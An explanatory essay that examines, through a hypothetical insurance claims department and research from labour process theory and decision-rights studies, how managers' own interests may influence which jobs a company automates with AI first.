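# How managers' self-interest shapes which jobs AI automates first

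## Who decides what a company automates

The people who decide which work a company hands over to artificial intelligence (AI) could lose their own jobs to it. Researchers who study automation usually ask which tasks a machine can do and at what price. A related question is who in the company makes the decision, and whether that person's own prospects affect which jobs are automated first. If managers protect themselves, AI should take over the work of clerks and junior staff sooner, and that of managers later, than its abilities and price alone would suggest.

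In a hypothetical insurance company, the head of claims has four deputies, each with two team leaders, who each manage ten clerks. The chief executive has asked her for a plan to use AI, and she can think of several. Under a clerk plan, software would read and settle routine claims, and most of the eighty clerks would lose their jobs. Under a deputy plan, it would divide work between teams, check for errors and write the weekly reports, which is most of what her deputies do. Under a merger plan, the figures would go straight to the chief executive, a neighbouring department would take over claims, and the company would eliminate her job. She knows the department better than anyone who will read her proposal, and nobody has offered her anything for recommending the merger.

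### Formal authority and real influence

Formally, the authority to choose which systems a company buys and which work they take over starts with the board of directors, not with a manager. Automating to cut costs fits the board's duty to shareholders. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it a shareholder-aligned decision under the prevailing view of a company's purpose.

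Estimates of how much the chief executive decides vary with who is asked. *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey, found that 72% of 640 chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI in their organisation. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), based on Verdantix's interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy, found that the chief executive makes the final decision on major AI investments at only 40% of firms, compared with 23% for the chief information officer or head of IT. The two surveys asked different questions, and BCG asked chief executives about themselves, which probably raised its figure. Job titles are also a poor guide to who decides, since 48% of the leaders Verdantix interviewed had a chief AI officer in their company, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision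 maker.

Lower down in companies, authority over IT varies even more, at least in older data. *Decentralization Versus Centralization in IT Governance*, in Communications of the ACM, summarises McElheran's study of about 3,000 US manufacturers as they stood in 1998. Local managers had the authority to buy servers, networks and company-wide software at some plants, while the corporate parent had it at others, often within the same firm. Headquarters tended to delegate these purchases to plants that brought in a large share of sales or made something outside the main line of business, and to keep control where plants had to coordinate production. Formal authority does not always hold in practice either. At Cisco, the network equipment maker, a "shadow" IT system grew up to meet local demands for data and reports that the official one did not meet.

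The head of claims' influence, though, comes from drawing up proposals, before anyone signs. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. In large organisations, where the relevant knowledge is scattered and hard to pass on, Fama and Jensen expect the people who have that knowledge to initiate and implement, while others ratify and monitor. This protects against managers who do not bear the consequences of their own decisions. In a small firm, one owner may do all four. But a board can only ratify proposals it receives. It can reject a plan to automate the clerks' jobs, but it is less likely to abolish the head of claims' job if nobody has proposed doing so.

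Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned this into a model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A principal (here, the chief executive) can always overrule an agent (the head of claims), and both can put effort into finding out what each possible project would yield. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one does better to approve whatever an informed agent suggests, because a blind pick could do real damage, and she can expect a fraction *α* of *B* from it. The closer *α* is to 1, the more nearly the two want the same thing. The principal's expected payoff is

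*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find out. The middle term is the agent's territory. Suppose the chief executive has a one-in-five chance of learning for herself what AI could do in claims, and the department head a nine-in-ten chance. Then the head's preference prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, with no formal authority at all. If *α* is 0.7, her plan brings in on average 70% of what the best plan would, and the chief executive is still right to sign it.

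In the model, the agent chooses which of the payoffs she has learned to pass on, so the head of claims can leave the merger out of her proposal without lying. A consultant who briefs the chief executive independently would raise *E* and leave the head less discretion. Overload does the opposite, and Aghion and Tirole single out a wide span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager, because each extra subordinate makes it harder to monitor the rest. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the structure of 3,454 US public firms from the online résumés of 18.1 million employees. They counted six layers on average and found that firms remove layers of management after adopting AI. This tends to widen the spans of the managers left at the top. If the model is right, the remaining managers below them gain real authority over what their busier superiors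 automate next.

Most of the direct evidence of this kind of influence predates AI. In *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process*, Pettigrew (1975) followed four computer purchases at a large English organisation between 1957 and 1968, with several suppliers competing for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers, the people through whom information reached the buyers, could shape the outcome to suit their own political position. Workers who are not managers can also influence adoption. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) gave soccer-ball makers in Pakistan a cost-saving technology. Few adopted it, because workers misinformed the owners, who had the formal right to decide. The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could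 use the technology, and adoption rose significantly.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to current systems, arguing that executives usually push for adoption and that managers with day-to-day authority can reshape, slow or stall it.

### Three interests under one name

The head of claims can therefore influence the outcome, but the phrase "managerial self-interest" makes her aims sound more obvious than they are. Economists call her situation an agency problem, a conflict that arises when someone hired to act for an owner has interests that differ from the owner's. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification among such problems. At least three separate motives could be shaping her proposal, and they would lead to different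 plans.

A department head who wants to keep her job has reason to oppose the merger but can be fairly relaxed about the other plans, unless they shrink her department too much. If the clerk plan takes it from eighty clerks to fifteen, somebody will ask why fifteen clerks need a department head, so she has a reason to stop the cuts early. A chief executive who wants to keep his job may have the opposite incentive. Half of the chief executives BCG surveyed believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right, and for them the safe course is to be seen automating.

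She may instead want to keep her unit from shrinking. Pay, status and power tend to grow with the number of people a manager runs, and economists call enlarging or protecting a unit for that reason empire building. A head of claims with this motive resists both the clerk plan and the deputy plan, so her self-interest protects ninety-two people's jobs. An outsider who expected self-interested managers to cut their subordinates' jobs first would wrongly conclude that she was selfless.

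Another motive is control of information. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Pettigrew examined how a gatekeeper filters what others learn during a decision about an innovation, and uncertainty about a new technology gives the gatekeeper more scope to do this. A manager who values this position might give up thirty clerks but fight a dashboard that eliminates no jobs, because it lets the chief executive see claims figures without asking her. Her deputies also filter what reaches her, and a system that reports on the teams to her alone would let her stop relying on them. She might then be glad to see the deputies go, whereas a manager guarding headcount would keep them.

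The prediction that managers will act in their own interest is too vague to test unless it specifies which managers and which interest. Without those details, it is compatible with a company automating clerks' jobs first, automating deputies' jobs first, or automating nothing for years.

### Spared is not the same as shielded

Shielding means sparing one's own job from automation although a machine could do the work at lower cost. If a company automates its claims clerks' jobs and keeps the head of claims, she may have shielded her own job. Outsiders can rarely observe whether a machine could have done it at lower cost.

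Part of the difficulty is that clerks would rank high on the list whoever was choosing. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, and researchers usually score it task by task. Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scale gives a task 1 if a large language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used these scores in a study of AI and jobs and put the exposure of office and administrative occupations at 90%. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which Párraga Pérez (2025) summarises in *Generative AI and Jobs*, also ranks clerical work among the most exposed, though it places only 3.3% of the world's workers in its top category.

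Exposure measures what AI can do and does not directly measure job loss. Displacement is the loss of posts, or of hiring into them, because a machine does the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) separates the steps between exposure and displacement. A firm has to adopt the system, then reassign particular tasks to it, and only then may employment change. A manager's interests can influence both adoption and reassignment, but so can many other factors. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, against a theoretical 94%, and it attributes gaps of this kind to model limitations, legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to verify the result. Managers' reluctance to use AI is another possible cause, but usage figures cannot distinguish it from the others.

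Cost can also spare a manager without any help from her. In Banerjee and colleagues' model the firm compares a person with an AI system on cost after adjusting for risk, which for the AI means unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. Part of the AI's cost is fixed, and falls per use the more often the firm uses the system. Apply that to claims. If setting up a system costs £400,000 whichever job it takes on, the bill comes to £5,000 for each of eighty clerks, £100,000 for each of four deputies, and the full £400,000 for one department head. A thoroughly disinterested owner might start with the clerks too. (The arithmetic weakens once a software vendor can sell the same automated department head to hundreds of insurers.)

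An experiment shows that the nature of the work affects managers' willingness to automate a job even when their own job is not at risk. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level capacity. Managers were randomly told either that the tasks were standardised and clearly structured or that they required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving. Those given the complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Most respondents to this survey are chief executives or board members, so few had a personal stake in whether a junior was hired. They were answering a hypothetical question, not making a real decision, but if judgement-heavy work puts managers off automating a trainee's job, it could put them off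 automating a department head's job for the same reason.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports on workshops that explored AI "clones" of managers. Many of the managers argued that higher-order decisions, creative judgement and relationships were hard to automate, while some workers thought project managers with little authority to make decisions were highly vulnerable. The managers may be right, but they have the most to gain from being believed, so their testimony cannot settle how hard their work is to automate.

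The same doubt applies to an oversight post, a job whose holder checks, approves or can overrule what an automated system does, because the head of claims could easily write one for herself. If she proposes that software settle the claims and that she sign off the difficult ones, the company may be getting a necessary safeguard or paying her for approvals it doesn't need. Better evidence of shielding would come from comparing posts that are about equally exposed and equally cheap to automate, where only one holder has a say over technology.

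Researchers have explained outcomes like the one in the claims department in very different ways. Labour process theory, which Harry Braverman began in 1974, is the study of how managers organise and control work and how workers respond. It holds that managers automate the work they want to control. On the decision-rights view, technology serves the interests of whoever chooses it, so the clerks' jobs were automated because the clerks had no part in the choice. On the efficiency view, cost and technical capability determine what is automated first, so the clerks' jobs would have been first whoever wrote the proposal.

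## The labour process view: managers automate the work they want to control

Labour process theorists would see the insurance company's plan for its clerks as a bid for control over claims work as well as a way to save on wages. Braverman, who founded the field, was an American socialist and former worker.

### From buying time to owning the method

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts from the observation that an employer who hires a worker buys a day of their time, but not a fixed amount of work. How much work gets done depends on the worker's experience and state of mind, the equipment and the supervision. With steel, by contrast, the employer knows what he has bought and can work out how much of its cost goes into each product. The employer wants as much work out of the day as he can get, but the worker has no such reason to hurry because he doesn't own the product.

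Early capitalists tried to get round this by buying finished work. Merchants gave materials to people who worked at home and paid them by the piece, and mine owners contracted with men who hired their own gangs of up to 150. The merchants lost materials to theft and received goods late and of uneven quality. Above all, they could not change how people did the work, because they had no part in it. According to Braverman, this is why owners began directing the work themselves.

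An owner could fix the hours and forbid talking, but the workers still knew far more than he did about how to do the job and how long it took. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who promoted "scientific management" around 1900, estimated that managers had less than a tenth of the workers' knowledge, as Mikamoto notes in *Real Subsumption and AI* (2026). Taylor also told a congressional committee that a workman who found a quicker method had every reason to keep it to himself.

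So Taylor set out to collect the knowledge. A machinist at a lathe had to make choices such as the cutting speed, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and Taylor counted twelve variables that affected the result. From 1880 he spent twenty-six years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests on them, which used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each step, and from then on his machinists had to follow those settings instead of their own judgement.

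Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's work. Managers gather what the workers know and reduce it to rules. They move planning from the workshop to an office. They use their monopoly of the knowledge to specify each step, including how long it should take. Braverman saw the separation of conception (deciding how to do a job) from execution (doing it) as central to this approach. Taylor illustrated his method with a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at a steelworks. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift and when to rest, and he loaded 47½ tons a day for $1.85, when the going rate for a day's work was $1.15. Taylor admitted that only one man in eight in the gang could physically keep up that pace.

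Machines come last in the sequence, after managers have broken a job down into written steps. Engineers can then build a machine to carry out some of those steps, and managers can set its pace. Even a device as crude as an assembly line's moving conveyor lets managers control how fast everyone works. Braverman's best evidence on machines came from James Bright, a Harvard Business School researcher who studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the 1950s, among them a bakery, an oil refinery and an engine plant. Bright ranked machinery on a scale of seventeen levels. The skill a job needed rose through the first four levels, as workers got power tools that they still had to guide. It fell after that, steeply once the machines could correct themselves. Bright offered this curve only as a suggested average, and it generalises from thirteen unusual plants.

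Braverman expected offices to go the same way. He thought the greatest obstacle to running an office like a factory was the information and decision-making capacity that key clerks carried in their heads. If he was right, the head of claims would first automate the work of the clerks who know which claims to approve and which to question, because she depends on them most.

He also gave a reason for dividing work that has nothing to do with control. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed early calculating machines, pointed out that an employer who splits a job into parts need pay skilled rates only for the skilled parts. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, quotes an eighteenth-century example from Birmingham. A man who stamped metal buttons earned 14 to 18 pence a day. A child who placed and removed the buttons for him earned one or two pence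 and doubled his output. At the lower wages, the labour cost of the man's original daily output falls from 14 pence to 7½. An employer with no wish to control anybody would still hire the child. The same change often gives an employer both cheaper workers and more control over them, so it is hard to tell afterwards what he wanted.

### Marglin, Landes and the origin of the boss

In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that employers in Britain's Industrial Revolution divided labour and built factories because this gave them a larger share of the product, even where it yielded no more output from the same inputs. Suppose a weaver works ten hours a day at home, and twelve in a factory for the same daily pay. The owner gets a fifth more cloth for the same wages, but the weaver produces no more per hour.

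In Berg's retelling of the argument, merchants under the putting-out system supplied materials to people working at home. The merchant gave each household one operation and kept the knowledge of buying and selling to himself, so no household could do without him. But he still lost materials to theft, and the workers still chose when and how hard they worked. Supervision in factories ended both. Marglin pointed out that workers used much the same jennies and hand looms in cottages as in the early factories, so better technology could not explain the move to factories.

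Marglin's version of the theory comes closest to describing a self-interested manager, because his boss arranges the work so that it cannot go on without a boss. A head of claims could do the same by splitting every claim between three teams, so that only she sees the whole claim. Automating the three parts separately would then leave her in her job.

The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to this kind of argument years before, asking why, if the capitalist contributes nothing, workers don't set up for themselves or hire the capital instead of working for its owner. Berg's material on home workers suggests one reason. Many were in debt to the merchant who supplied them and could not easily take materials from anyone else.

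The economic historian David Landes replied to Marglin in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986). He argued that splitting up the work let masters give the simple steps to cheap labour and undersell their competitors. It also helped inventors see which movements a machine could imitate, because they could watch people repeat one movement all day. Landes conceded that employers wanted more control over their workers, but argued that cottage production was so cheap that factories succeeded only once they had power-driven machines.

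Berg faults Marglin for leaving out the machine, which gave owners a firmer hold on the pace of work than any overseer could, and Landes for making the machines sound irresistible. Yet a mob destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767, and on the eve of the French Revolution France had fewer than 900 jennies to England's 20,000. Her most telling case is the water frame, the spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. A replica in the Science Museum in London spins well when turned by hand, so cottagers could have used small versions at home. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which needed a water mill to be profitable. The historian R. L. Hills, whom Berg quotes, suspects Arkwright realised that people would copy a small machine in private until his patent was worthless.

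If Hills is right, Arkwright's interest in his patent helped move spinning into mills. That supports Marglin's general claim that the interests of the people choosing a technology shape the choice. But Arkwright was an owner protecting his income, as were Marglin's merchants. Unlike salaried managers, they had no superior who could abolish their jobs.

### Who writes the program

The most detailed modern case comes from American metalworking after the Second World War. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Mass producers could afford special automatic equipment, but about three-quarters of the industry's production came in batches of fifty or fewer, which skilled machinists made by guiding general-purpose tools. Engineers found two ways to automate the machinists' work.

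General Electric built record-playback, a way of automating machine tools, at Schenectady in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then reproduced them. Under numerical control, the rival method, a programmer works from the engineering drawing and writes the dimensions and cutting instructions as numbers, which reach the machine on a tape. Either way, the machine can repeat the part without a craftsman guiding every cut. But for each new part, record-playback requires a machinist to make the first one, whereas with numerical control somebody in an office can write the program.

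In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that numerical control did not win on merit. The US Air Force paid for the research, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed a working milling machine in 1952. According to Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million on development between 1949 and 1959, yet the machines still performed poorly and cost more than small firms could pay. The designers had assumed that programming would be trivial because they did not realise how much unwritten knowledge machinists had. Hamilton (1997) studied four similar projects in Britain in the mid-1950s. The backers never found the market they expected and abandoned all the early projects. Numerical control's success in America therefore owed a good deal to a wealthy customer. Noble also argued that the powerful institutions that made the choice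 preferred a machine that took control away from the shop floor, and that the two methods never competed openly.

The Air Force also had a technical reason to choose numerical control. Aircraft parts have compound curves, which are slow to machine if the machinist has to calculate while cutting, and much easier once the shape has been coded. Braverman, who was as suspicious of management's motives as Noble, listed this among the method's real technical advantages. Record-playback can copy only what a machinist has already made, and Noble acknowledged its early technical shortcomings. A customer who cared only about aircraft parts might have made the same choice.

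How companies used the machines is a better test of motive, since the technology does not determine who writes the programs. Braverman argued that machinists already had the knowledge of metal-cutting that programming required, and that nothing practical stopped companies from letting them do it. He claimed that companies almost never did. Instead, they divided the job between a programmer (often a graduate of a two-year college), a woman who punched the tape at little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator who tended the machine. One company that replied to a University of Michigan survey reported that training a conventional operator cost about twelve times as much as training one for numerical control.

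"Almost never" turned out to be too strong. In an exchange with Fallows in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die firm in Michigan, agreed that aerospace companies had split programming from cutting. But he wrote that those companies had fewer than 10% of the machines in use. Most of the rest were in job shops, which make small batches to order, and there he saw the opposite of deskilling. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history of the machines but was far less persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner had a business interest in the question, but Maryellen Kelley, an academic with no such interest, surveyed production managers at US metalworking plants in 1987 and also found that operators wrote programs at many plants, especially smaller ones.

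The owner of a twenty-person shop probably wants as much control over his machinists as an aircraft manufacturer does, but he may not have enough programming to keep a specialist busy, in which case splitting the job saves him nothing. Braverman described the same thing in boiler-making, where a cheaper worker took over marking the steel plates only in shops with enough work to justify it. An owner who works a few yards from his machinists may have other ways of controlling them, but the pattern still suggests that scale and wage costs determined who wrote the programs at least as often as a wish for control did.

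### Control and consent

Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who had worked as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, thought Braverman had left out half of what makes people work. The operators he worked beside had turned their piece-rate quotas into a game, and played it hard. Carter's *Defending Marx and Braverman* describes the theory Burawoy built. In that theory, employers need workers' consent, and too much separation of conception from execution destroys it, because people who have no say in their work become openly hostile and output suffers. Too little separation is risky for the owner, because workers can then see how much of what they produce goes to him. Managers therefore have to keep the separation between these extremes.

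If Burawoy is right, a manager may have good reason not to automate some work that she could, because the discretion it gives workers wins their cooperation. She may also have cheaper ways to control them than a machine. Richard Edwards, whose work Carter also discusses, distinguished control built into machinery from control through job grades, rewards and penalties. A company whose clerks behave well because they want promotion has less need for software that watches them.

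Paul Thompson, who became the leading figure in the field after Braverman, loosened the theory the most. He kept a "control imperative", the tendency of employers to seek greater control over work, but said that it does not determine the kind or level of control they will choose. They may narrow a worker's discretion or widen it. Thompson's version is difficult to refute, and it does not help predict which jobs a company will automate first.

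Carter defends Braverman's theory by arguing that it describes a tendency, which can meet obstacles without being false. Braverman himself wrote that management achieves full control "only within definite limits and unevenly among industries". Carter also doubts that consent matters as much as Burawoy believed, since workers may know that their employer exploits them and comply because they need the wage. Carter's reading is fair to Braverman's text. But to predict the order of automation from the theory, we need to know which obstacles matter, and Braverman gave only hints, such as his remark about boiler shops.

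### Managers as instruments and as targets

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), which drew on his time at General Electric, describes a town where machines have displaced nearly all the production workers. The engineers and managers live across the river and still have their jobs (*Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, Monthly Review). Braverman did not expect most managers to be spared in this way.

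Braverman put top executives in the same class as the owners. They mostly come from the same families, hold shares and act for capital, so their personal interests largely match their function. He argued that foremen, minor managers and technical specialists receive a small share of capital's rewards but also sell their time like anybody else, and that owners use on them the methods that managers use on workers. Management had itself become a labour process, with its own departments, supervisors and routine tasks, and he expected companies to subdivide those tasks too. He quoted with approval a General Motors psychologist who had compared the computer's effect on middle managers to the assembly line's effect on factory workers. But he thought owners start to simplify a specialty only once enough people work in it to make the effort worthwhile, and he saw no need to predict that lower managers'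 work would be simplified as clerks' work had been in the near future.

The theory is mainly about the function managers perform for owners. Managers seek control over work because profit depends on it, and they would do so even if their own jobs were safe. The chief executive therefore has the same reason to capture the head of claims' knowledge as the head of claims has to capture her clerks' knowledge, but the clerks' work is automated first because there are eighty of them.

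Managers' personal interest does drive events in Braverman's account of secretaries, of whom the United States had about 2.75 million by 1970. He attributed their spread down the hierarchy partly to managers overrating the value of their own time, and partly to the prestige of having a personal secretary, who could also handle private errands. Top managers watched with amusement until the cost threatened the balance sheet. Even then they hesitated, because such privileges secured the loyalty of the lower managers through whom they ran the company. Eventually they moved to pool the typing and assign one assistant to every four to eight managers, aiming to cut secretarial staff to a half, a quarter or less of its previous size.

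This is empire building, and in Braverman's account owners curbed it late and reluctantly. He wrote as if they would always curb it eventually, but he gave no reason why a privilege that cost less, or that nobody above the manager could see, would not last indefinitely. A manager's own job might be such a privilege.

### AI and the manager in the middle

Mikamoto, of Fukushima University, argues that AI lets owners do without managers as go-betweens. She starts from Marx's idea of "real subsumption", in which owners reshape the work itself instead of merely giving orders to people who carry on in the old way. Workers resist this because it strips them of their knowledge, and on her reading of Braverman the manager's role was to overcome that resistance. AI systems collect the knowledge as data while people work, so she concludes that owners no longer need managers to extract it.

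She offers two main examples. Nichirei Foods, Japan's largest frozen-food company, introduced a Hitachi system that learns from past plans to assign workers to production lines, a task that experts used to do from experience. The brewer Kirin developed a system with the Mitsubishi Research Institute that works out the best combination of ingredients and fermentation times, which used to be done by professional brewers who took a decade or more to train.

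However, managers do not seem to have lost out at either company. The planners and brewers did, and managers use the new systems. Mikamoto writes that Nichirei's managers can now make plans easily without relying on the experts. This is the transfer from skilled staff to management that Braverman described. Mikamoto's material comes from a company press release and news reports of 2017 and 2020, and she does not count managers' posts before and after the systems were introduced. Kirin also had to interview skilled workers at each of its factories to build its system, so it depended on the brewers' willingness to talk. The cutters in Pakistan, by contrast, misled their employers about a new technology. Burawoy's point about consent in the engine plant applies equally here.

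She adds that AI replaces managers only as far as owners allow, and only after the balance of power between owners and workers has settled. She also expects that a new kind of management may appear, whose job is to make workers follow the AI.

Other recent writers in the same tradition think that this has already happened. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), an essay that also appeared in New Labor Forum, credits Braverman with noticing that management and technology were combining in a way that has since become increasingly oppressive. On this view, machinery both strengthens managers' control and makes workers redundant. Monthly Review places AI at the end of a long process in which knowledge passes from workers to management. The usual example is algorithmic management, software that allocates, times and rates work. Mikamoto reports that platform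 workers have gone on strike for a say over such software. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, wants employers to explain in plain language how it reaches decisions. Both groups evidently believe that somebody at the company controls the software, whether or not a supervisor stands between it and the workers.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "management", which can mean either directing other people's work or the people employed to do so. Owners can use AI to direct work more extensively while employing fewer managers. Ewens and Giroud's finding that firms remove layers of managers after adopting AI is consistent with this, but it does not establish that software took over those managers' work. Labour process theorists would expect each layer of managers to automate the work of the layer below. They have much less to say about whose work is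 automated first when two managers on the same level do work that is equally easy to automate, but only one sits on the committee that buys the software.

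## The decision-rights view: technology serves whoever chooses it

On the decision-rights view, a manager on the committee that buys the software is more likely to keep her job than a colleague at the same level who is not on it and whose work is equally easy to automate. Decision rights over technology are the authority to choose which systems a company buys and which work those systems take over. People who hold this view expect the same software to remove a layer of managers at one firm and enlarge it at another, depending on who has that authority. Unlike Braverman, they need not assume that managers act for the owners. A deputy in a claims department, for example, may use a new system against head office or against another deputy.

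### Who gained from computers in American cities

The view owes much to Kenneth Kraemer's research group at the University of California, Irvine, which began studying computers in American local government in the 1970s. Reformers hoped that computers would make city halls more businesslike, and scholars disagreed about who would gain power from them. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, tested five answers. Professional managers might gain because they could use the data to control their departments. Technical planners might gain because only they understood the machines. Elected mayors and councils might gain because they formally ran the city. Power might also be shared so widely that everybody gained a little. The fifth answer, "reinforcement", was that whoever already dominated a particular city would gain.

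The researchers collected their data in 1976 in 42 cities of more than 50,000 people, all of which already used computers. They gave officials questionnaires, wrote a case history of each city, and scored whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. By their scoring, computing had changed the influence of at least one kind of official in about 80% of the cities. Planners and city managers each gained influence in about 27%, and mayors in 19%. City councils gained in 5% and lost in 20%.

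Everyone except the councils seemed to have gained a little power. But one official's gains did not go along with other officials' gains in the same city, as they should have if power were widely shared. Mayors tended to gain in cities with strong mayors, and managers in cities where a professional manager ran the administration. In the larger cities, where departments had more independence, the planners and the departments gained. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement fitted the results best.

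The researchers called the shifts subtle and limited. The scores were also their own judgements, made at one point in time, and someone who knows that a city has a powerful mayor may be quicker to notice the mayor benefiting. Still, other work by the same group reached similar conclusions. Dutton and Kraemer argued in *Technology and Urban Management* that the more a city's systems are designed to inform top managers, the more control those managers gain over their subordinates. Kling and Kraemer found in *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981) that local governments used computers to widen the choices of senior administrators more than those of citizens. The group later published its findings in a book, *Computers and Politics* (1982), which James Danziger wrote with several colleagues.

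By 1995 personal computers had replaced many of the terminals, and lower managers had far more information at their desks. Kraemer, Dedrick and King still concluded in *The Impact of Information Technology on City Government in the United States* (1995) that computers neither centralise nor decentralise an organisation by themselves. A network that gives a junior manager enough information to decide also lets her superiors check what she decided, so the organisation can use it to centralise or decentralise decisions.

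### The accountants who kept two sets of books

The city studies cover influence over decisions but leave open how the people in control turn a computer system to their advantage. M. Lynne Markus, an information systems researcher, traced this step by step inside two companies. In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (MIS stands for management information system), Markus (1980) reconstructed the history of a financial system called FIS at Golden Triangle, a chemical and energy company with sales of more than $3 billion.

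Before FIS, each division's accountants recorded transactions however they liked and sent head office only summaries. If something unusual had happened, they could explain it away before anybody above them saw the figures. From 1975, FIS put every transaction into one database, which the head office accountants controlled and could search whenever they wanted. The divisional accountants still had to type everything in.

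One division wrote angry memos. Another kept its old ledgers alongside FIS, which doubled its recording work, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two sets of books disagreed. This lasted two years, until somebody took the ledgers away. The head office accountants were delighted with FIS and surprised by the "troublemakers".

Markus traced the design to a 1967 merger that created a new accounting group at head office. Its chief, Howard, had no authority over the divisions' accountants. He got his figures through Spade, the controller of the chemical divisions, who had hired him years before and with whom he got on badly. Howard's group decided that the company needed a new system, and in 1972 it bought a software package that left each division with its own database, much as before. The design team then spent more than two and a half years modifying the package to replace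 the divisions' databases with a single one at head office. The official purpose was to use modern database techniques. But the unmodified package would already have consolidated the accounts without taking the data away from the divisions, so the modification is the best evidence in the case that the group wanted control.

Markus tested two of the more innocent explanations for the resistance. The first is that the software was slow, often broke down and was awkward for the divisional accountants who entered the data. But the company had fixed most of these faults by March 1978, and a year later the accountants still refused to use FIS to analyse the profits of individual products. The second is that nobody consulted the accountants until 1974. Markus argues that the lack of consultation and the design had the same cause, because a group that wants to take control of the data has good reason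 to keep its present owners off the design team.

Howard's group also had a legitimate reason to want the system. Golden Triangle was buying and selling businesses so often that its accountants could hardly combine the divisions' results by hand any more. His rivalry with Spade may have affected the design more than the decision to computerise, though one head office accountant told Markus that the company might never have started FIS if it had abolished Spade's job a few years earlier. (It did abolish the job in 1975, in a reorganisation.)

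Her other case is closer to that of two managers on the same level. A manufacturer, JHM, introduced a planning system at two plants that had run their own affairs. Athens cast metal parts and Capital City finished them, so late deliveries from Athens made Capital City late too. Both plants lost some independence to divisional headquarters, but the system would let Capital City see Athens's schedules. Capital City adopted it enthusiastically. Athens kept its own system and entered data in the new one only to satisfy headquarters. The Athens production staff began using the new system properly in 1979, when orders had grown too numerous to schedule in their heads.

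Resistance also limited what the system did. Howard's group got the company's financial accounts but never the analysis of product profits, because the divisions would not supply the data in the form it required. So the person who chooses a system does not fully control what it does, and anyone applying the decision-rights view has to ask who runs the system as well as who bought it. *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, the version of the article published in Communications of the ACM in 1983, argues similarly that people resist because of how a particular design interacts with their organisation. Installers who look only at the users' characters or the quality of the software miss this.

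### From information to jobs

Markus's accountants were fighting over information, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) applied the same reasoning to jobs in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*. Earlier studies disagreed about whether computers reduce or increase the number of middle managers, who rank above first-line supervisors and below department heads. Pinsonneault and Kraemer proposed that the result depends on who controls computing and on whether the organisation makes its other decisions at the top or lower down. They argued that middle managers mostly pass on information and apply set rules in a centralised organisation, but use their own judgement in a decentralised one.

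| | Other decisions centralised | Other decisions decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| **Top managers control computing** | Large cut in middle managers | Small cut |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small increase | Large increase |

Top managers want to cut middle management because software may be cheaper than a manager, and because a system that reports directly to them stops subordinates from withholding or distorting information. Middle managers want to protect their own units, and an automation project can bring them extra technical staff and equipment, as well as a way around head office's controls.

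In the insurance company, the middle managers are the four deputies to the head of claims. Suppose the chief executive's office chooses the software, and the deputies spend their time compiling reports and dividing up work. The software can do most of this, and the people choosing it want it to, so the company merges the deputies' jobs and keeps fewer deputies. If the deputies instead settle disputed claims on their own authority, the chief executive would still like fewer of them but can automate only their reports. He might cut one, or keep all four while the rest of the company grows.

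If the deputies control the software and mainly settle disputes, they can hand the routine decisions to a system, use the time for harder cases, and may soon ask for a fifth deputy. If their work is mainly routine, they would be easy to replace, so they have to choose more carefully. They might choose a system that flags unusual claims for a deputy to review over one that settles them. This creates oversight posts, though Pinsonneault and Kraemer expect only a small increase because the deputies start with so little work that needs judgement.

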